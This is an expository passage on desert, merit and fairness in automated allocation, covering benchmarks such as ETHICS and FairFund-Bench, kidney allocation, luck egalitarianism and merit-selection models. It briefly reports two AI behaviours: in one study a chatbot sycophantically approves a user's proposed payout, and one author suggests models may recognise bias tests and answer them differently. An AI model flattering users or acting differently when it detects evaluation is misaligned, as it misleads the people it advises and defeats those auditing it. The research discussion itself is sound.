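A designer who can't find a formula for desert can have a program learn from human judgements. The designer can collect many cases, ask people what each person deserves, and train a model to predict their answers. It takes less work to describe the case to a language model, which has already learned from a huge amount of human writing, and ask it what each person deserves. The town council could paste the three flood victims' applications into a chatbot and tell it to divide the $20,000.

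Either way, the program learns deservingness judgements, meaning what people say someone deserves, which may differ from what that person does deserve. This leaves three things to check: whether the program agrees with people, whether its answers stay the same when only irrelevant details change, and whether they are right. Agreement with people establishes only the first. A program could match a prejudiced public and repeat its prejudices, and one that paid applicants in alphabetical order would be consistent but ignore what they deserve.

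### The desert task in ETHICS

*Aligning AI with Shared Human Values* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) introduced ETHICS, a dataset of more than 130,000 examples for testing whether language models can predict widely shared moral judgements. One part consists of claims of the form "X deserves Y because of Z". Crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, wrote the claims in sets of four, two reasonable and two unreasonable, that differed only slightly in wording. For instance, a customer might deserve a refund because her kettle arrived broken, but not because it arrived on a Tuesday.

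A claim is "reasonable" here if an impartial observer could see why an ordinary person would make it in typical circumstances, whether or not it is true. Ruth's and Tomas's claims to the relief money could both be reasonable, even though the fund can't pay both in full. The task also mixes desert with merit and entitlement, which Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge are different. A model could therefore do well partly by recognising entitlements.

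Other workers relabelled the claims, and the researchers threw out any without strong agreement among the workers. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the cases where a council would most want help. A claim about whether Idris deserves less because he let his insurance lapse would probably have been thrown out. All the workers were English speakers from the United States, Canada and Great Britain.

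A model got credit for a set only if it classified all four claims correctly, so random guessing would score about 6 per cent. The best model in 2020, ALBERT-xxlarge, got 60 per cent of sets right on the ordinary test and 38 per cent on a harder one, from which the researchers had removed examples with easy cues. GPT-3, which was given a few examples but no special training, got 15 and 12 per cent. These scores combine desert with a second task about impartiality. They are also lower than the models' accuracy on single claims. A model that classified 88 per cent of single claims correctly, with independent errors, would get 60 per cent of sets right.

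Later models do better. *JETHICS* (2025), a Japanese dataset with a similar design, reports desert scores separately and again requires a model to get all related examples right. GPT-4o scored 73 per cent and the smaller GPT-4o-mini 42 per cent. Both models are old, and desert scores for newer ones are scarce, partly because some researchers who reuse ETHICS leave out the desert claims. *Decomposed Trust* (2025), for example, tests only everyday moral judgements.

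The desert claims can also test a model's consistency. *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026) describes an experiment that adds an emotion to the start of each claim, so that the speaker feels angry or happy while saying what they deserve. The model's rating should not change, because a broken kettle justifies a refund whatever the customer's mood.

Matching human judgements can make a model less consistent. In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), models judged whether public assistance should rise, fall or stay the same in cases such as a patient who needs $225 for home oxygen. Many models recommended more help in a sad condition than in a neutral one, as people do, although the sadness had nothing to do with the patient.

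### How much fault costs an applicant

The most detailed test of how language models treat fault comes from Lukk (2026), in *FairFund-Bench*. He wrote 15 stories about people who need money for medical costs, rent or education, using 1.3 million real campaigns on the crowdfunding site GoFundMe as a guide. Each story has five versions that give different accounts of how the need arose. In one, the applicant is two months behind on the rent after losing the use of a car:

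- **No cause:** the applicant has no reliable transport and has had to drop most shifts at work.
- **Outside cause:** an accident damaged the car.
- **Own choice:** the applicant put off having engine trouble checked, and the car broke down.
- **Stigmatised cause:** the applicant was caught drink-driving and had an accident.
- **Stigmatised cause with redemption:** the same thing happened, but the applicant takes responsibility and has started counselling.

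Lukk then varied the applicants' names to suggest one of four racial groups and one of two genders, which produced 600 requests. Fourteen models from seven companies rated single requests from 1 to 5, ranked several requests by priority, and divided $10,000 among several applicants. The models had to answer in numbers without explanation, and Lukk switched off or limited extended reasoning where he could.

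When a model saw all five versions of one story together, an equal split would have given each applicant $2,000. The models instead paid much more to applicants who were less at fault:

| Comparison | Average difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Outside cause over own choice | $469 | $336 to $603 |
| Own choice over stigmatised cause | $691 | $543 to $840 |
| Stigmatised cause with redemption over the same cause without it | $795 | $355 to $1,234 |

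On average, an applicant with an outside cause got $1,160 more than one with a stigmatised cause and no redemption, a gap of more than half an equal share. The last figure in the table depends heavily on one model, Grok 4.20, which paid $3,508 extra for redemption. The other 13 models averaged about $590. All three differences went in the same direction for every model on every task, except that Mistral Large rated outside causes and own choices almost the same.

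### Race, gender and the format of the test

Names made much less difference to the money. When requests were identical except for the names, the average gap was $36 between white applicants and other groups, and $25 between men and women. When each name came with a different story, the gaps grew to $121 and $102.

The gaps were small in the first format because the models nearly always split the money equally, and the median model did so every time. With different stories, equal splits fell to 2 per cent of cases for race and 28 per cent for gender. Unlike race and gender, fault usually led to an unequal split even when it was the only difference between the requests, and the median model then split the money equally only 3 per cent of the time.

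Lukk suggests that the models may have detected a test for bias or learned how to answer similar tests during training. A more charitable explanation is that equal shares are correct when applicants differ only in name, but the same principle should hold when their stories differ, and the gaps reappeared in those cases.

The other two tasks even gave different results for which groups the models favoured. When models rated requests one at a time, they gave Black applicants 0.09 points more than white applicants, Hispanic applicants 0.06 more and Asian applicants 0.05 more. When they ranked requests side by side, Asian applicants came 0.07 places behind white applicants. Hispanic applicants seemed to come 0.04 places behind, though the true difference could be zero, and Black applicants did about as well as white ones. An auditor who used only ratings would conclude that the models favour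 minorities, but might conclude the opposite from rankings alone.

Lukk concludes that fault matters several times more than race or gender, and in some comparisons more than ten times as much. This probably exaggerates the difference, because the fault gaps in the table come from requests with the same story, while the larger race and gender gaps come from requests with different ones. In a subset of cases where the stories differed, the median model gave only $165 more for an outside cause than for the applicant's own choice, about 8 per cent of an equal share among five applicants. The $121 race gap is about 5 per cent of an equal share among four. The comparison is rough because one figure is a median and the other a mean, but fault's lead seems much smaller when the requests are more realistic.

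Small changes to the instructions also affect the amounts. When Lukk told the models to consider who was "most deserving of support", the $165 gap rose to $381, and the bonus for redemption rose from $100 to $467. A council that added this phrase to its prompt would more than double the penalty for fault without deciding how large the penalty should be. The gap also rose to $280 when he told them to consider who would benefit most. This is odd, because a month's rent helps a tenant just as much whether their car broke down through neglect or bad luck.

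### Whether the models match people

Lukk scores each model on "deservingness alignment", using survey research on how people in Western countries judge welfare claimants. People care about how much control claimants had over their hardship, their attitude, what they have given to others, whether they belong to the same group as the person judging, and how much they need. The score covers only control. Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.33) and Claude Opus 4.6 (1.30) scored highest, and the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite (0.46) scored lowest.

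A high score means that a model made large distinctions in the expected direction. The score is not capped at the size of the distinctions people would make, so a model that gave drink-drivers nothing could outscore one that gave them slightly less than everyone else. Lukk's results show that the models make distinctions in the same direction as people, but not whether those distinctions are too large, because he did not have people divide the same $10,000. The distinctions may be too large, since models in Takemoto's crash dilemmas followed the majority's preferences with fewer exceptions than people did.

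*Fair Like Us?* (Han, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compares models directly with people on a different kind of division, using questions that 150 people had answered. In a typical question, four pirates share ten pieces of treasure. One pirate values the whole treasure at $236 and receives a trophy and a jacket worth $73 to him, more than a quarter of the total. The person or model takes his place and says whether the share is acceptable. In other versions, they can swap with another pirate, and declining to swap counts as judging the share fair.

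The seven models in the main comparison gave the same answer as the matching person between 55 and 67 per cent of the time. Larger models did no better. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, matched people 61 per cent of the time, while the much smaller Phi-4 reached 67 per cent. Agreement was highest when the share was very small or very large, where people also agree most with one another.

Most of the models were stricter than people. They usually accepted a division in which nobody would prefer another pirate's share, but rejected many less perfect divisions that people accepted. They were also less generous. When they could make a swap that helped another pirate but left them worse off, most models never did, while a substantial fraction of people did.

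Han and colleagues deliberately left out need and merit, and no pirate did more than another to find the treasure, so their study provides no direct evidence about merit or contribution. But their results reveal a problem for anyone who trains a model to agree with people about desert. Suppose 60 per cent of the town thinks Idris should get less than Tomas, and 40 per cent thinks they should get the same. A model that always gives the majority's answer will agree with a randomly chosen resident 60 per cent of the time. A model that gives each answer as often as the residents do will agree only 52 per cent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so training for agreement rewards a model for ignoring the minority.

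Something like this happened when Han and colleagues trained two models on the human answers. Phi-4 improved on some questions by adopting the most common answer, without getting better at telling fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma-3 became much less accurate on the questions about swapping. Han and colleagues think the available data are too limited to teach a model how people judge fairness, but don't rule out that more data would help.

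Language models also have biases when they divide goods among other people. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (2025) found that they mostly chose efficient divisions, where nobody could gain without someone else losing, even when the shares were very unequal. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, found that several models told to be fair tended to raise total welfare instead of spreading benefits equally. Models followed a particular standard best when the instructions stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fairness". If the same is true of "deserve", a designer who uses a language model to avoid writing a formula may still have to write one.

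### Separating effort from luck

None of these tests shows whether a model rewards effort more than luck. Economists can test this in people. In *Are Elites Meritocratic and Efficiency-Seeking?* (2025), two workers encrypt text, and one of them wins the larger payment. A third person, the spectator, can then move money from the winner to the loser. In one condition, a coin flip decides the winner, and in another, the worker who completed more encryptions wins. If spectators leave more money with the winner in the second condition, they are rewarding performance. In a third condition, a coin flip decides again, but the loser receives only 50 cents of each dollar taken from the winner, which shows how much spectators care about waste.

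Almås, Cappelen and Tungodden found that people in both the United States and Norway accepted far more inequality when it came from merit than from luck. The cost of moving money made almost no difference. But Americans accepted significantly more inequality than Norwegians in identical situations, and the MBA students in the encryption study chose more unequal divisions than the average American. There is therefore no single "human judgement" about merit for a model to learn, and someone has to choose whose judgements it learns. A fund based on Norwegians' choices would pay losers more than one based on MBA students' choices.

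The same design would work on a language model, which could play the spectator in both conditions. A model that only advises a person is harder to test, because it may just agree with them. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) includes a conversation in which a user is deciding how much of a contest winner's $3 to give the loser. There is a 25 per cent chance that luck decided the contest. The user suggests 50 cents because the winner showed more effort and skill, and the chatbot calls this consistent.

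The user's answer is defensible. Someone who would split the money equally after a coin flip but leave it all with the winner after a real contest should give the loser about 38 cents on average (0.25 × $1.50). But the chatbot approved the amount without doing any such calculation. If it approves whatever each user proposes, it will match every user's judgement but help them pay identical losers different amounts.

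People's judgements about effort also have features that a designer may not want to copy:

- In an experiment by Andre (2023), in *Shallow Meritocracy*, Americans decided how much money workers deserved for their effort. Some workers faced circumstances that discouraged them from working hard, but participants did not allow for this.
- People accept inequality from talent more readily than inequality from luck, even after researchers account for what they believe individuals can control. NHH's *The talent paradox* (2026) reports that people seem to think individuals own what their talent produces once they have acted on it.
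- Receiving a reward can itself change what people think they are rewarding. *Misperceiving economic success* (2025) found that economic rewards altered people's beliefs about how far success depends on effort rather than luck, and that these beliefs affected how much inequality they accepted.

A model trained on such judgements could learn all three patterns. Its agreement with people would be high in each case, so its designer would need a reason other than disagreement with people to correct it.

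### Who should get a kidney

Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg (2021), in *How AI Can Aid Bioethics*, propose a way to correct human judgements before a program relies on them. They describe a transplant surgeon who woke at 3 a.m. to learn that a kidney was available, and had a few minutes to choose who would receive it. He was tired, had no time to read the patients' charts, and probably liked some of them more than others. A program could tell such a surgeon what he would have decided if he had been thinking clearly and had better information.

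Researchers first ask the public and medical staff which facts about patients should affect the choice between them, and which should not. They combine answers that mean the same thing, add facts that ethicists consider relevant, and check the list with new participants. Then they present pairs of patients in which these facts favour different patients, such as a younger patient who drinks heavily and an older one who doesn't drink. Participants choose one of the patients or flip a coin, and the researchers use machine learning to find the model that best predicts each participant's choices.

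Researchers use conflicts because people are better at naming relevant facts than at saying how much each one counts. How much a fact counts can also depend on other facts. Having five children may count in a patient's favour, but perhaps not if he has a conviction for child abuse.

The last step is to estimate what participants would have chosen without common sources of error:

- **Ignorance:** researchers give people different amounts of information and measure how their choices change.
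- **Confusion:** they describe patients by three, six or nine facts, and see whether some facts matter only when there are too many to follow.
- **Bias:** they hide facts such as race, then check whether others, such as a postal code, have let the same bias back in.

In early surveys, most participants agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not matter, and that urgency, waiting time and the chance of success should matter. They disagreed about criminal records and dependants. Most also thought that smoking and alcohol or drug abuse should count, whether they occurred before or after the patient learned of the disease.

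People still disagree after considering the same facts, so a program that learns from them needs a way to handle the disagreement. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people and language models chose between patients who differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependants. People's answers varied, but the models gave nearly the same answer every time. *Aligning with Heterogeneous Preferences for Kidney Exchange* (2020) proposes a method that learns how moral preferences vary across people and draws from that range each time it matches patients with kidneys. This gives minority views some influence, but a patient might miss out on a kidney because the program happened to draw a harsh set of preferences.

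### Whether fault for the illness should count

We can't tell from the survey answers about drinking what people think drinkers deserve. A participant may prefer the patient who doesn't drink because a new kidney will probably last longer in his body, a reason unrelated to desert. Or she may think that a patient who ruined his own kidneys has a weaker claim, or just disapprove of drinkers. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg leave open whether past drinking matters to people only when it caused the disease, and say that separate experiments are needed.

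One such experiment could compare two patients who drank equally heavily in the past, have both stopped, and have the same chance of a successful transplant. Drinking caused one patient's kidney failure, and an inherited disease caused the other's. If participants favour the patient with the inherited disease, they are probably responding to fault for the illness. If they choose between these two at random but still prefer a lifelong non-drinker to either, disapproval of drinking is a better explanation.

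The experiment may show that most people do count fault, and there is a serious argument for doing so. Someone has to go without a kidney, and Kauppinen's reasoning about crashes suggests that the loss should go to the person who knowingly helped to create the need for it. This argument treats fault as something like liability, so it doesn't depend on the claim that heavy drinkers deserve to die.

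There are at least two arguments against it. The first is that treatment should depend on need, not fault, as Goodin's emergency room case suggests, and a transplant list seems similar. This argument would rule out a penalty even if doctors were certain of the cause of the disease, and no survey can show whether it is correct. The second is that the cause is often uncertain. If drinking caused the kidney failure of 60 per cent of patients with a given history, a penalty for that history would wrongly penalise the other 40 per cent. This argument favours a smaller penalty, or none when the evidence is weak.

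Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg accept this limit. They want the doctor to make the final decision, and they claim only that the corrected judgements are evidence of which choice is right, not what makes it right. That modest claim is reasonable when the errors are as obvious as a tired surgeon's. The evidence is weaker when people have the facts right and still disagree about fault.

Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, makes a related point about language models, which developers often train on ratings of their answers. A model that earns high ratings is aligned with the rating procedure, but that procedure may be unjust, since a discriminatory policy could be very popular. The kidney method excludes race partly because most participants said race should not matter. If most had said it should, the researchers would have needed another reason to exclude it. A hospital likewise needs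 a reason other than public opinion to decide whether drinking should count, even if most of the public has said it should.

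## The objection that merit depends on luck and unequal opportunity

People accept inequality more readily when it comes from talent than when it comes from luck, but having a talent is also a matter of luck. Some children are born musical, and some have parents who can pay for lessons. An orchestra that hires the best violinist therefore rewards luck as well as skill, and so does a program that ranks applicants by test score. Critics of merit conclude that the people selected do not deserve what they get, or at least that the selection was unfair.

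### Whether anyone can deserve anything

A common form of the argument has three premises:

1. Nobody deserves their natural talents or their upbringing.
2. Merit, and even effort, depends wholly on talent and upbringing.
3. Nobody deserves anything that rests wholly on things they do not deserve.

It follows that nobody deserves a reward for merit or effort.

John Rawls thought that natural talents are morally arbitrary, and people often credit this argument to him. The Bleeding Heart Libertarians blog post *Rawls and Desert* explains that he applied this idea to intelligence and business sense as well as inherited wealth. This is why he imagined people choosing principles of justice without knowing whether they would be rich or talented. But Crooked Timber's blog post *Rawls against desert* (2004) describes the full argument as misattributed to him, and the older Stanford Encyclopedia of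 Philosophy entry says only that some passages suggest it. Rawls did not need the argument, because a government can refuse to treat talent as a reason for higher pay without believing that nobody deserves anything.

The hardest premise to deny is that nobody deserves their talent or upbringing. The cellist Mstislav Rostropovich was born with his gift and had done nothing to earn it. Still, calling something "undeserved" often suggests that somebody else should have had it, as with a stolen prize, and nobody else had a better claim to Rostropovich's talent.

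The premise that merit and effort depend *wholly* on luck and opportunity is less secure. If people's choices also make some difference, the argument shows only that they deserve less than they think. If earlier causes determine everything people do, so that choices make no difference of their own, the argument applies to much more than jobs and pay. A burglar would not deserve punishment, and a manager who rejected women out of prejudice would not deserve blame. Some philosophers accept this, but many others think people can be responsible for actions that have earlier causes.

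The last premise implies that a desert base must itself be deserved. Robert Nozick and Alan Zaitchik both rejected this idea. One reason to reject it is that it leads to a regress. Suppose Ruth deserves the town's thanks for her ten years of work on the flood defences, and that the work depended on her patience. On this premise, she must also deserve her patience. If she earned it through practice, she must deserve whatever made her practise, and so on back to something she had before she had done anything. Nobody could pass this test, even in a world where every child had the same genes and schooling, so the premise rules out desert whatever the facts about luck.

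A supporter could accept that desert is impossible. But the premise also fails for victims, such as the restaurant customers who deserve compensation for an illness they did not deserve. The supporter could limit the premise to rewards for achievement, but would then have to explain why a student must deserve her intelligence to deserve a good grade, when the customers need not deserve their illness to deserve compensation.

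The older encyclopedia entry also gives a version based on the responsibility condition. In this version, genes, early training and environment determine every possible desert base, and nobody is responsible for those causes, so nobody is responsible for any desert base. The argument requires assuming that people are responsible for an action only if they are responsible for its causes, and that assumption leads to the same regress.

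Even if the argument succeeded, it would support less than critics of merit often want. Bleeding Heart Libertarians points out that calling something undeserved normally implies that something else would have been deserved. If the argument shows that Greta does not deserve a $6,000 bonus for her work at the printing firm, Kofi does not deserve it either. The argument would remove one reason for paying them differently but give no reason to pay them the same. To support equal pay, a critic needs a further premise, such as that equal shares are fair unless something justifies a difference.

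One can also reject desert in economic matters without mentioning luck. According to the current Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that claims to deserve economic benefits are either invalid or claims of justice of some other kind.

A more modest objection about luck still holds. In *Justice and the Meritocratic State*, Mulligan (2018) says the fastest runner normally deserves the medal, but that her claim to it weakens or disappears if someone hobbled the other runners before the race. Those runners can object to being compared with her whether or not anyone deserves to have been born fast.

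### Keeping choice and removing luck

Luck egalitarians try to remove unfair advantages like this one without giving up responsibility. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin distinguished brute luck, which befalls people whatever they choose, from option luck, which is the outcome of a risk someone chose to take. If no insurer would cover Tomas's street, the loss of his home was bad brute luck. Idris chose to let his insurance lapse, so his loss was bad option luck. A luck egalitarian would therefore say that Tomas has a claim to help that Idris lacks.

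Luck egalitarianism resembles a desert theory, but some versions object only to inequality. Suppose two bakers earn the same although one worked all day and the other slept. A desert theorist would object, but a luck egalitarian of this kind would not.

Luck egalitarians also have to separate choice from luck, which is no easier than separating hard work from talent. Arif Khan, Manis and Stoyanovich (2021), in *Fairness as Equality of Opportunity*, describe a child who grows up in a circus family and has a gift for acrobatics. Her parents notice her practising and give her more training, which encourages her to practise harder. Her skill comes from both her effort and her family, and no one can calculate how much came from each.

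Philosophers who write about fairness in machine learning discuss an internship that requires fluent English and Spanish. The employer ranks applicants by a Spanish exam. Every student had to take a language class and could have chosen Spanish, but only some did. Many Hispanic students learned Spanish at home and are fluent whether or not they took the class.

The exam fails a test called counterfactual fairness, which requires a program to make the same decision about a person as it would have if they had belonged to a different group. A Hispanic applicant who learned Spanish at home might have failed the exam if she had not been Hispanic. But the result doesn't seem unfair to an applicant who had the chance to learn Spanish and chose French. A luck egalitarian can accept that result because the applicant's lack of Spanish reflects his own choice.

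This defence does not fully succeed, because students who learned Spanish at home could use their language class to learn French as well, an advantage that nobody else could choose. A strict luck egalitarian should object to that, at least slightly. The defence would fail completely if only some schools had taught Spanish.

Merit and desert lead to different conclusions here, as they did for Marc and Lena. If desert is based on effort, a student who became fluent in Spanish by studying deserves the place more than an equally fluent one who learned it at home. But their fluency counts equally as merit, because the employer's Spanish-speaking clients have no reason to care how an intern learned the language.

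### Three kinds of equal opportunity

Disputes about merit are often about timing. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter on discrimination and machine learning, reports Roemer's view that people disagree about "when the competition starts". Someone who has lost a job to a rival may think the differences between them arose in a fair contest, while the employer thinks they arose earlier, when one of them had better schools. Formal, fair and luck-egalitarian equality of opportunity differ on when the competition starts.

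| Kind of equality | When measured merit counts | What a program should do |
|---|---|---|
| Formal | From the moment someone applies | Ignore group and background |
| Fair | Once people have had equal chances to develop their talents | Adjust for unequal schooling |
| Luck-egalitarian | Only as far as it reflects choice | Compare people within similar circumstances |

Under formal equality of opportunity, a position is open to everyone and goes to the most qualified applicant. Programmers often try to achieve this by deleting protected traits such as race and gender from the data. This is rarely enough, because a program can often infer a person's group from other data. But removing information can still help. Arif Khan and colleagues give the example of the American "Ban the Box" campaign, which seeks laws that stop employers from asking about criminal records in the initial application.

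Formal equality also requires an accurate test. The SAT, an American university entrance exam, overestimates students who can afford a lot of preparation and underestimates those who cannot. To find such errors, an auditor has to compare results between groups, and so needs to know which group each student belongs to, even if the program ignores that information.

The philosopher Bernard Williams described a society that satisfies formal equality but still seems unfair. Any child can compete to become a warrior, but only warriors' children get enough food and training to win. Formal equality does not account for what happens before or after the contest. Winners gain experience that helps them win again. A borrower with poor credit may get a loan at such a high rate that he defaults, which makes his credit even worse.

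These effects can hide discrimination. In an example from Arif Khan and colleagues, an investment bank gives women smaller portfolios than men and promotes them more slowly. When a senior post opens, the men have more experience, so a program that ignores gender ranks them higher. The philosopher Elizabeth Anderson calls this "discrimination laundering".

Rawls's principle of fair equality of opportunity holds that people with the same talent and motivation should have the same prospects, however rich or poor their parents are. It applies mainly to schools and other institutions that shape people from childhood. By the time someone applies for a job, it is too late to improve their schooling, so computer scientists have turned the principle into a rule for adjusting scores. Some go further and require demographic parity, assuming that talent and motivation are equally common in every group.

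Texas adjusts for unequal schooling by guaranteeing a place at a state university to anyone who finishes in the top 10 per cent of their high school class. A student at a poor school competes with classmates who had the same teachers, so no one has to estimate how much those teachers lowered her grades.

Luck egalitarians would also remove the effects of natural talent, since nobody chooses it. Under Roemer's method, a program would rank applicants only against others of the same type, defined by circumstances such as race, gender and disability. Someone with an average score may have made an exceptional effort for a person in her position. The method avoids splitting each score into effort and luck, but it provides no way to choose between the top applicants from two groups when there is only one job. The designer also has to decide what counts as a circumstance.

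### Two applicants from different schools

Suppose a hospital pharmacy uses a program to choose between two applicants for a technician's job. Hanna and Joel are equally talented and have worked equally hard, which earns them 60 points each on the pharmacy's test. Hanna's school added 25 points and Joel's added 10, so she scores 85 and he scores 70.

A program that follows formal equality hires Hanna. A program that adjusts for schooling adds 15 points to Joel's score, so the two candidates tie. They also tie if the program ranks each of them against people from similar circumstances, provided that scores at the two schools differ only by those 15 points.

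The two adjustments give different results if Joel also has less natural talent and scores 65. Correcting for school raises him to 80, so Hanna gets the job. A strict luck egalitarian would still call it a tie, because Joel and Hanna worked equally hard. Roemer's method would also produce a tie only if the designer counted talent as a circumstance, and the pharmacy has no way to measure talent separately from schooling.

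Suppose that technicians who score 85 make three errors in every 1,000 prescriptions, and those who score 70 make six. The job involves 20,000 prescriptions a year. If Joel scores 70, hiring him leads to 120 errors a year and hiring Hanna leads to 60. Breaking the tie with a coin toss leads to 90 on average, or 30 more than hiring Hanna. Those additional errors affect patients, who did not cause the difference between the schools.

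Before accepting that trade-off, the pharmacy should find out what the 15 points measure. Hanna's school may have taught her more pharmacology or how to pass tests. If 10 of the points come from exam technique, she is as skilled as an ordinary applicant who scores 75. If errors fall steadily as skill rises, she would make 100 errors a year, only 20 fewer than Joel. Formal equality would also require correcting her score, because the test overestimates her skill. People who disagree about justice could therefore agree to subtract those 10 points and argue only about the remaining five.

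Those five points are a real difference in skill. Arif Khan and colleagues argue that employers need people who are qualified, not people who would have been qualified in other circumstances. Likewise, a bank needs borrowers who will repay. Lending someone a large sum he cannot repay, on the grounds that he could have repaid it with a better start in life, would probably harm him as well as the bank.

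They suggest a compromise in which a law firm treats every certified paralegal as qualified and chooses among those who apply by lottery. This works when skill above the minimum makes little difference. It works poorly for the pharmacy, because errors halve as scores rise from 70 to 85 points.

Training Joel would be better for the patients, but someone has to pay for it. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that employers pay if they have to compensate for past disadvantage, and taxpayers pay if the government equalises schools. A university has more reason than a pharmacy to accept the cost, because its purpose is to teach. The case for adjusting scores is therefore stronger in admissions than in hiring for a senior job, where applicants have had years to show what they can do.

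### Merit selection over generations

If colleges select by merit and also make people more qualified, an early advantage could last for generations. Pokharel, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies*, built a mathematical model to find out when this happens. To give merit selection a favourable test, they assumed that the college measures qualifications perfectly and never discriminates.

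The model has two groups of equal size. Everyone is either highly qualified or less qualified, and the college has places for less than half the population. It admits highly qualified people first. If there are too few places for all of them, the groups split the places in proportion to their numbers of highly qualified members. If places are left over, the groups split those in proportion to their numbers of less qualified members. Pokharel and colleagues prove that this is the only deterministic rule that fills every place, always puts the highly qualified first, and gives equally qualified people in both groups the same admission rate.

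People's qualifications can then change:

- Anyone who attends college becomes or remains highly qualified with probability *p*.
- A highly qualified person who misses out remains highly qualified with a much lower probability, *q*.
- A less qualified person who misses out stays less qualified.

The next generation starts with the resulting qualifications, and the college selects again.

In this version, differences between the groups disappear on average, as the share of highly qualified members in each group approaches αp. With α = 0.3 and p = 0.9, that share is 27 per cent, even if the groups started at 10 and 70 per cent.

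The gap can take a long time to close, and an old advantage lasts longer when college helps people more reliably. Near the final state, the model's equations imply that the gap halves in about five generations when p is 0.9 and in nearly 50 when p is 0.99.

Chance also creates new gaps, especially in small groups. In simulations of 100 generations with places for a tenth of the population, when groups had about ten people each, one group could end up with all the highly qualified people. Pokharel and colleagues think this matters for promotions and prestigious fellowships, where few people compete. University populations are usually too large for chance alone to have much effect.

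In a second version, members of the leading group who miss out on college have a small extra chance, ε, of being highly qualified in the next generation, for example because successful people help others in their group to find work. This makes the gap permanent. With α = 0.3, p = 0.9 and an extra chance of 3 percentage points, the equations settle at about 35 per cent highly qualified in the leading group and 20 per cent in the other. The leading group gets about 62 per cent of the places. If the extra chance reaches 15 percentage points, the trailing group ends up with no highly qualified members and no places.

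A more detailed simulation, with 500 people in each group and ability measured on a continuous scale, gave similar results. College added one point of ability on average. Without a group advantage, the groups took about equal shares of the college places. When members of the leading group who did not attend college gained an average of 0.06 points, that group took about 60 per cent of the places. When the average gain was 0.24 points or more, it often took over 70 per cent. Adding places narrowed the gap but did not close it.

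These results support only part of the objection to merit. In the model, selection by merit does not create a permanent gap, and without the group advantage, old gaps fade. The lasting harm comes from networks outside the college, but the college still gives places to people because of qualifications those networks helped them gain. An auditor who checked one year's admissions would find nothing wrong, because equally qualified people always have the same chance of admission.

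Families can also have unequal chances when the groups they belong to are equal. In the version without a group advantage, all the highly qualified people get a place once the groups are equal, as do about 4 per cent of the others when α = 0.3 and p = 0.9. If each person in the model stands for a family line, a child who inherits high qualifications has a 90 per cent chance of keeping them, while any other child has a less than 4 per cent chance of gaining them. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity would still be far from met, even though neither group is behind.

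The model is deliberately simple. It assumes that unqualified people almost never rise without college, that the number of places never changes, and that the groups never mix. Pokharel and colleagues expect the same general pattern in richer models, but the exact percentages are not forecasts for any real university.

### What selection by merit protects

Defenders of merit can accept much of this objection. Mulligan's theory requires equal opportunity, so he would give every child roughly equal health care and education, and prevent inherited wealth from giving anyone a head start. Employers could not favour relatives or try to represent each group equally.

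This is a demanding standard for existing societies. Mulligan cites an average estimate of 0.6 for the intergenerational elasticity of earnings in the United States, compared with 0.2 in Canada, Finland and Denmark. An elasticity of 0.6 means that if one parent earns 10 per cent more than another, their child will typically earn about 6 per cent more than the other parent's child. By his standard, many successful Americans have at best a weakened claim to deserve their success.

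Merit also gives people a clear complaint against nepotism and discrimination, as Marc would have if the conductor's nephew got the orchestra seat. Even someone who believes that nobody deserves anything can object that the audience will hear worse music, and that objection assumes that playing well is a good reason to hire someone.

This protection depends on who defines merit. *Relative notions of fairness* points out that an employer could aim to hire whoever will accept the lowest salary, and treat people who would accept the same pay as equally qualified. A family firm could count being a relative as a qualification. A rule against nepotism therefore has to both limit what employers may count as merit and require them to follow their own standard.

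Desert can sometimes protect people from an employer's definition of merit. Applicants who plan to have children may take long leave, so an employer who cares only about uninterrupted work will rate them lower. They can reply that they did everything a good candidate should do and deserve the same chance as anyone equally able and hard-working. They could not make this reply if luck made all desert impossible.

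Employers also have reason to select by merit because other people depend on the work. The pharmacy's patients need accurate prescriptions, and some of them may have gone to Joel's school. If only pharmacies in poor areas adjusted scores, people who had already received a worse education would also face more errors with their medicine.

The pharmacy could hire Hanna now, while the government pays for Joel to take the pharmacology course his school did not offer. He could then apply for the next job knowing what she knows today. But by then Hanna would have a year's experience, and a program that counted experience as merit would rank her above him again.

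## The objection that machines cannot measure desert and should not judge it

The choice between Hanna and Joel was easy to set out because the example stated how hard each had worked and how many points each school had added. A real program has only a test score and an application form, and critics doubt that any machine could work out from these what someone deserves. Some also argue that a machine should not judge desert even if it could do so correctly.

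The first doubt, about whether desert can be measured, predates computers. Baiasu, in *Distributive justice and the epistemological argument against desert*, interprets Rawls's critique of desert as questioning whether the notion could be applied in practice. According to one version of the argument, even if luck cancels only part of each person's claim to deserve something, nobody can tell how large that part is, so institutions should leave desert out of their decisions.

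Imperfect measurements of desert can still be good enough for distributing rewards. Suppose Greta did 60 per cent of the work at a printing firm, and the firm's records are accurate to within 5 percentage points. A bonus based on those records would be closer to what she deserves than an equal split. The objection is stronger for penalties, because a firm that can't tell whether Greta stole from the till can choose not to punish her.

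### What the records leave out

To train a program to predict something, a designer needs past cases with known answers. Kuppler and colleagues describe a job centre that predicts who will be unemployed in six months. The centre can later check how often it was right. But waiting does not reveal how hard an applicant tried or whether a claimant meant to deceive, so the designer has to train the program on a proxy for effort or intent.

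A program's inability to measure desert is a serious problem when it is supposed to detect fault. Suppose two people on benefits each fail to report $300 of earnings. One forgot and the other lied, but their files look the same. A program that compares claims with tax records will find a mismatch in both. If the benefits office treats every mismatch as fraud, it will punish someone for forgetting.

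The office can't easily find out how often this happens. Its data list a past claimant as a cheat only if an investigator caught her, so cheats who got away are listed as honest. If investigators mostly visited one part of town, the program will associate that part with cheating.

### A fraud detector that is usually wrong about the people it flags

Suppose the office solves these problems and gets a detector that catches 95 per cent of cheats and wrongly flags only 5 per cent of honest people. One per cent of the town's 10,000 claimants cheat.

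| | Cheats (100) | Honest claimants (9,900) |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 95 | 495 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 9,405 |

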